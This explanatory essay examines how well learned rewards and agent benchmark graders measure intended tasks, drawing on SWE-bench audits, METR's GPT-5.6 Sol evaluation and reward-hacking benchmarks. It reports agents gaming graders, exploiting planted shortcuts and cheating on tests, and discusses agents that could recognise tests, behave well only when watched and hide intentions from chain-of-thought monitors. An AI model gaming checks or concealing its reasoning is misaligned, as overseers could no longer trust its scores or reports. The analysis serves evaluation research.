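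Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a trusted proxy, Rₚ, to a large body of human data once, and then comparing each new learned reward with the proxy. The EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality:

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, Rₚ) + D(Rₚ, R)

If the distance between a learned reward and the proxy is 0.10, and the proxy is at most 0.05 from the intended reward, then by the triangle inequality the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the intended reward. This saves effort when a benchmark's designers can consult the intended reward only a limited number of times. If nobody can consult it, the distance between the proxy and the intended reward is unknown, and the inequality gives no upper limit.

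The same inequality can still show that a learned reward is wrong. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one is 0.2 or more from the intended reward, whatever that is. Agreement between learned rewards is weaker evidence that they are right. Gleave and colleagues argue that rewards from different methods or data are more likely to be right when they form a large cluster. But every method that learned from the evaluator who could not see suppressed error messages would arrive at the same wrong reward, so the results would form a tight cluster.

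Retraining can also test a learned reward without numerical scores from people. If a new agent has a higher learned return than the original, but everyone who watches both prefers the original, the learned reward contradicts a preference people are sure about. This refutes the reward, just as scoring a crash above a parked car would. Such a comparison is particularly informative because training on the learned reward encouraged the new agent's behaviour.

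Failures in experiments with a chosen reward probably carry over to real use better than successes do. McKinney and colleagues generated preferences using the exact formula for human choice that the learning algorithm assumed, and the learned rewards still failed to train new agents. Real people follow that formula less closely, and their mistakes are unlikely to fix the problem.

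## Do the scores of language-model agents measure the intended task?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line and a file editor, to work through a task in many steps. A benchmark for such agents consists of a set of tasks and a grader, the program or model that scores the finished work. The grader serves as the reward function. It usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a benchmark score is an average return that includes every grading error.

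A grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Suppose an agent really solves a share a of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of its correct solutions and accepts a share g of everything else it submits. Then

score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × g

With a = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the agent scores 0.48 if g is 0. If g is 0.3, it scores 0.60, which equals a only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel.

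If r and g are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the errors shift and rescale all scores in the same way and do not change the ranking. But both can depend on the agent, especially g, since some agents find ways to make the grader accept failures. An agent that solves only half the tasks but gets half of its failures accepted scores 0.65, while an honest agent with the same r scores 0.48.

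### Correct work that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a fault, which it has to repair. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen and accepts the repair only if it passes them all. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to remove faulty ones.

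OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description did not mention; one problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

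The figure of 59.4 per cent covers only the audited problems, which were chosen because a strong model, o3, often failed them, and faulty tests are more likely among such problems. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, but the true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. The audit would also miss most tests that accept incorrect solutions, because those would mostly belong to problems that o3 passed.

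Strict tests also favour models that have memorized the problems. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems, so those problems must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the description omitted. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent).

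OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

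This second audit found that some tests were too strict and some descriptions were vague or misleading, but other tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the most common one for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the software agents did so for 4.1 per cent.

Models must have passed many broken tasks to get their scores. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 per cent. A model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lax tests, good guesses about unstated requirements or prior knowledge of the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks language models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

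OpenAI conducted both audits, and it competes on these benchmarks. It benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures, although its finding that the models had memorised answers counts against them. An outside audit of randomly chosen tasks would give a better estimate of how many are faulty.

### Three time horizons for one model

Accepting wrong work can distort a score far more. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, found an extreme case in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long an agent can keep running.

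METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a behaviour as cheating if it improves the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's estimated horizon depends on how attempts that involve cheating are treated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
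|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because a horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50 per cent success. The curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the time a human takes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50 per cent at about 8.5 hours. If a more generous grader raises the second figure to 60 per cent, the crossing moves to about 50 hours, and at 70 per cent to about 1,250. A few disputed attempts on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon by a large factor.

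METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do, and puts the estimate far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, and would also bias the estimate if the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

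The choice also affects comparisons with competitors' models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A horizon of over 270 hours would presumably put Sol ahead of both.

How to score cheating depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A customer who wants to know whether Sol will do a job as asked should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what Sol could do at its best should treat a cheating attempt more like a missing result. METR, which was mainly interested in capability, fell back on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for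 its post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How often do agents game their graders?

Estimates of how often agents engage in reward hacking vary widely. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small data-analysis problems, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. Two language models judged the results, and 57.1 per cent of their verdicts were "reward hacking". In half the runs, the instructions warned agents against invalid strategies, which lowered the rate from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed the test more often with the warning than without it.

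In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 per cent. Only eight earned any reward. Setting those eight scores to zero did not change any model's rank or lower any model's average by more than 0.13 points.

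The planted shortcuts explain part of the difference. An agent can use a shortcut only if one exists and the agent finds it, so the rate on a benchmark is roughly

share of runs with a usable shortcut × share of those in which the agent uses it

Prasad and colleagues put a shortcut into every task, whereas Cole and colleagues tried to remove all shortcuts from theirs. If agents in both settings used 57.1 per cent of the available shortcuts, the 1.3 per cent rate in the engineering trials would mean that only about 2.3 per cent of those trials had a usable shortcut. The BaitBench figure therefore does not show how often ordinary benchmark scores are false.

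But rates of shortcut use also differ between benchmarks that all contain planted shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added leaked information and flawed rules to text-based games and tested 12 models. On average, the models used a shortcut in 17.2 per cent of runs. BaitBench also tested four of these models.

| Model | Rate in BaitBench | Rate in the text games |
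|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

A model's tendency to game graders is evidently not fixed, so one benchmark cannot measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of the four models in BaitBench but nearly the lowest average in the games, where its rate ranges from 0 to 36 per cent depending on the kind of shortcut. Kimi K2.5's rate in BaitBench appears low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 46.8 per cent.

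Grader design also affects how often agents exploit shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts of the kind that occur in ordinary work, and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Simple changes to the environment then cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, removing 87.7 per cent of the exploits, without making the agents less successful. BaitBench's warning achieved a similar cut of 6.2 points, but this was only about a tenth of the exploits in that study.

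In OWE-Bench, a separate program grades the finished work on hidden cases, and attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score. This explains why so few attempts paid off. It could also explain why attempts were rare, but only if agents noticed that there was little to exploit. The difficulty of the tasks would suggest more attempts, since even the best model scored only 54.6 per cent, and Thaman found, as did Roth and colleagues, that agents exploit more when tasks are harder. However, the engineering tasks have no pass mark, so an agent can nearly always raise its score by honest work. In a few preliminary experiments, Prasad and colleagues likewise saw less cheating where agents could keep making small legitimate improvements.

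The definitions also differ, and neither is stricter overall. Cole and colleagues count a trial if the agent's commands show it pursuing the score without doing the intended work, even if it gains nothing. BaitBench's judges look at the submitted solution. They are also told to count "ordinary optimization" that ends in a gap between the public and the hidden score, so an agent that fits a standard model and benefits from the shortcut without noticing it could count as gaming. But the judges do not count forbidden use of the test answers if the final submission does not depend on it. Agents often did this in one of the three tasks, which had the lowest rate of gaming, 16.3 per cent, against 72.5 and 82.5 per cent for the others.

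OWE-Bench would probably contain much more gaming by BaitBench's definition. Its agents can test their work on provided cases but are graded on hidden ones. Every model did worse on the hidden cases, by 18 points on average. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues report this gap separately, as a failure to generalise. The gap affects the ranking more than the exploits do, since scoring models on the provided cases would lift Gemini 4 Argon from eighth place to fifth.

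It is harder to establish whether an agent knows it is gaming a grader. For six of BaitBench's seven agents, another model judge found signs of awareness in at least 88 per cent of gaming runs, but it counted an agent as aware if the agent merely named the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 per cent of its gaming runs and questioned its validity in 1.1 per cent. It may have taken the instruction to get the best score literally.

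The two benchmarks also tested different models. Those in OWE-Bench are newer, and their developers may have trained them to cheat less. Training does seem to affect how often models cheat. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same base model, but R1-Zero learned mainly by reinforcement learning, and Thaman found an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero and 0.6 per cent for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

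Shortcuts in every task and a definition that includes accidental gaming could together explain most of the gap between 57.1 and 1.3 per cent, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Running the same agents on both benchmarks and applying both definitions to the records would separate the two effects.

### Testing the grader first

A stress test runs a grader on work of known quality. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues checked that missing or invalid work received the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution received the score they expected. They also told agents to get the highest score possible without doing the engineering, and gave some of these agents the grader's source code. About 400 tasks passed the automatic checks, and 26 entered the benchmark after reviews that also covered difficulty and clarity.

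Such tests mainly check whether incorrect work passes. The SWE-bench audits show that graders should also be tested on several correct solutions that differ from the reference, because a grader that rejects any of them is checking for something other than the task.

Evaluators can instead test the agent by planting shortcuts. For each shortcut in their games, Roth and colleagues wrote a rule that returns 1 if the agent's action uses it and 0 otherwise. The rule needs no judge and always gives the same result for the same action. It can still count an innocent action, such as opening a file that contains a leaked answer and then ignoring the answer. It also cannot detect shortcuts that nobody planted, which are the ones that threaten the validity of an ordinary score.

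### The error rates of judges

Where no rule exists, researchers need people or language models to judge which runs were gamed. The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on how common gaming is. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of gamed runs and 5 per cent of honest ones. If 57.1 per cent of runs are gamed, as in BaitBench, 96 per cent of its flags are correct. If 38 of 2,912 runs are gamed, as in OWE-Bench, it would flag about 34 gamed runs and 144 honest ones, so only 19 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cole and colleagues checked every finding by hand before counting it, which removes false positives but does not recover gamed runs that the judges missed.

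BaitBench's two judges gave the same verdict on 93.6 per cent of runs (kappa 0.872). A third judge, from a developer whose models were not tested, put the overall rate of gaming at 59.5 per cent. But on the task with the lowest rate, kappa was only 0.52, and one judge found nearly twice as much gaming as the other. All the judges used the same broad definition of gaming, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

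Thaman used rules to classify the runs and then audited samples by hand. Of 50 flagged runs, 3 were false alarms, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. But a sample that small is compatible with exploits in up to about 6 per cent of all unflagged runs. The average exploit rate before the environment changed was only about 6.5 per cent, so the rules could have missed nearly as many exploits as they found.

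Automatic detectors for conventional reinforcement learning have similar error rates. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, mostly from games and simulated robots. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of the gamed episodes, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. Two of the six need a measure of the true objective to compare with the proxy reward, and evaluators usually lack one.

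### Re-scoring saved runs

Benchmarks often save a step-by-step record of each run and the files the agent produced. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, use these records to decide whether a recorded pass can be trusted. They rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved files, trace whether the answer came from work the agent did, and compare the agent's final report with what happened. They also repeat the task five times to see whether the result stays in the same band, such as pass or fail. They trust a pass only if it clears all four checks.

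The checks covered five agents on each of two benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Cleared re-grading and repetition | 34 | 90 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |
| 95% interval | 15.0 to 32.6% | 35.2 to 49.5% |

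The other passes failed for several reasons, so this does not show that agents cheated on most of them. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed because the result changed when the agent tried again, and only 19 failed the check on where the answer came from. On Agents' Last Exam, 31 of 84 failed that check, but this includes runs in which the check was inconclusive. A pass can also fail because the grader cannot run outside the original system.

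Unstable scores are a reliability problem. Passes that did not repeat had lower scores on average in the new runs, as expected if luck had helped them the first time. Even five repeats give only a rough result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25.3 per cent of 87 tasks in one set of repeats, and on 46.0 per cent of 50 tasks drawn from the same 87 in another.

The check on where answers came from relies partly on a language model, which flags a run only by a majority of three votes. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed by hand all 63 flagged runs from two of the agents on Agents' Last Exam. They also inserted unearned answers into runs that the check had not flagged. The check caught 36 of 38 cases of the kind it was built to catch, but only 2 of 45 of a kind that leaves a more convincing trace, so the number of flagged runs is a minimum for the number with unearned answers.

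Re-scoring also repeats the faults of the original grader. Tests that are too strict reject the same correct work again, and tests that check too little pass the same incomplete work. Re-scoring can show that a recorded pass is doubtful, but validating the tests requires an audit like those done on SWE-bench.

### Can a test of a very capable agent be both safe and valid?

These checks assume that an agent behaves in a test much as it would in use. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that tests of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies. Such an agent may have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and therefore a reason to behave well while they are watching. *Position* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma. Testing an agent in the real world could do irreversible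 harm, but in a safe simulation the agent may recognise the test and behave harmlessly until it is over.

The strength of the argument depends on how often the agent recognises the test. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test. If a dangerous agent recognises the test 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 per cent. At 90 per cent, a pass lowers it only to about 18 per cent. If a dangerous agent always recognises the test, a pass leaves the chance of danger at 20 per cent, and repeating the test does not help. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

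In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) tried to make realistic tests safer. They let AutoGPT, an early language-model agent, act on the open internet while a monitor checked its actions and stopped unsafe tests. This approach helps only if the monitor recognises a harmful action in time, and they expected such testing to become harder as agents grew more capable.

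A stronger reply is that testers can have evidence besides the agent's outward behaviour. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and OpenAI shared incidents its monitoring had found in internal use. Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment and still cheated fairly openly, so recognising a test had not made it behave well. METR found this reassuring because it suggests OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. In the example, a tester who can read the agent's reasoning may catch a dangerous agent even when it recognises the test, which makes a pass informative again.

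This reply depends on the model's reasoning continuing to reflect its intentions. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release evaluations do not provide. Sol's visible cheating does not refute Cohen and colleagues, who were writing about more capable agents. Their argument would again apply to an agent that could control what its reasoning reveals.
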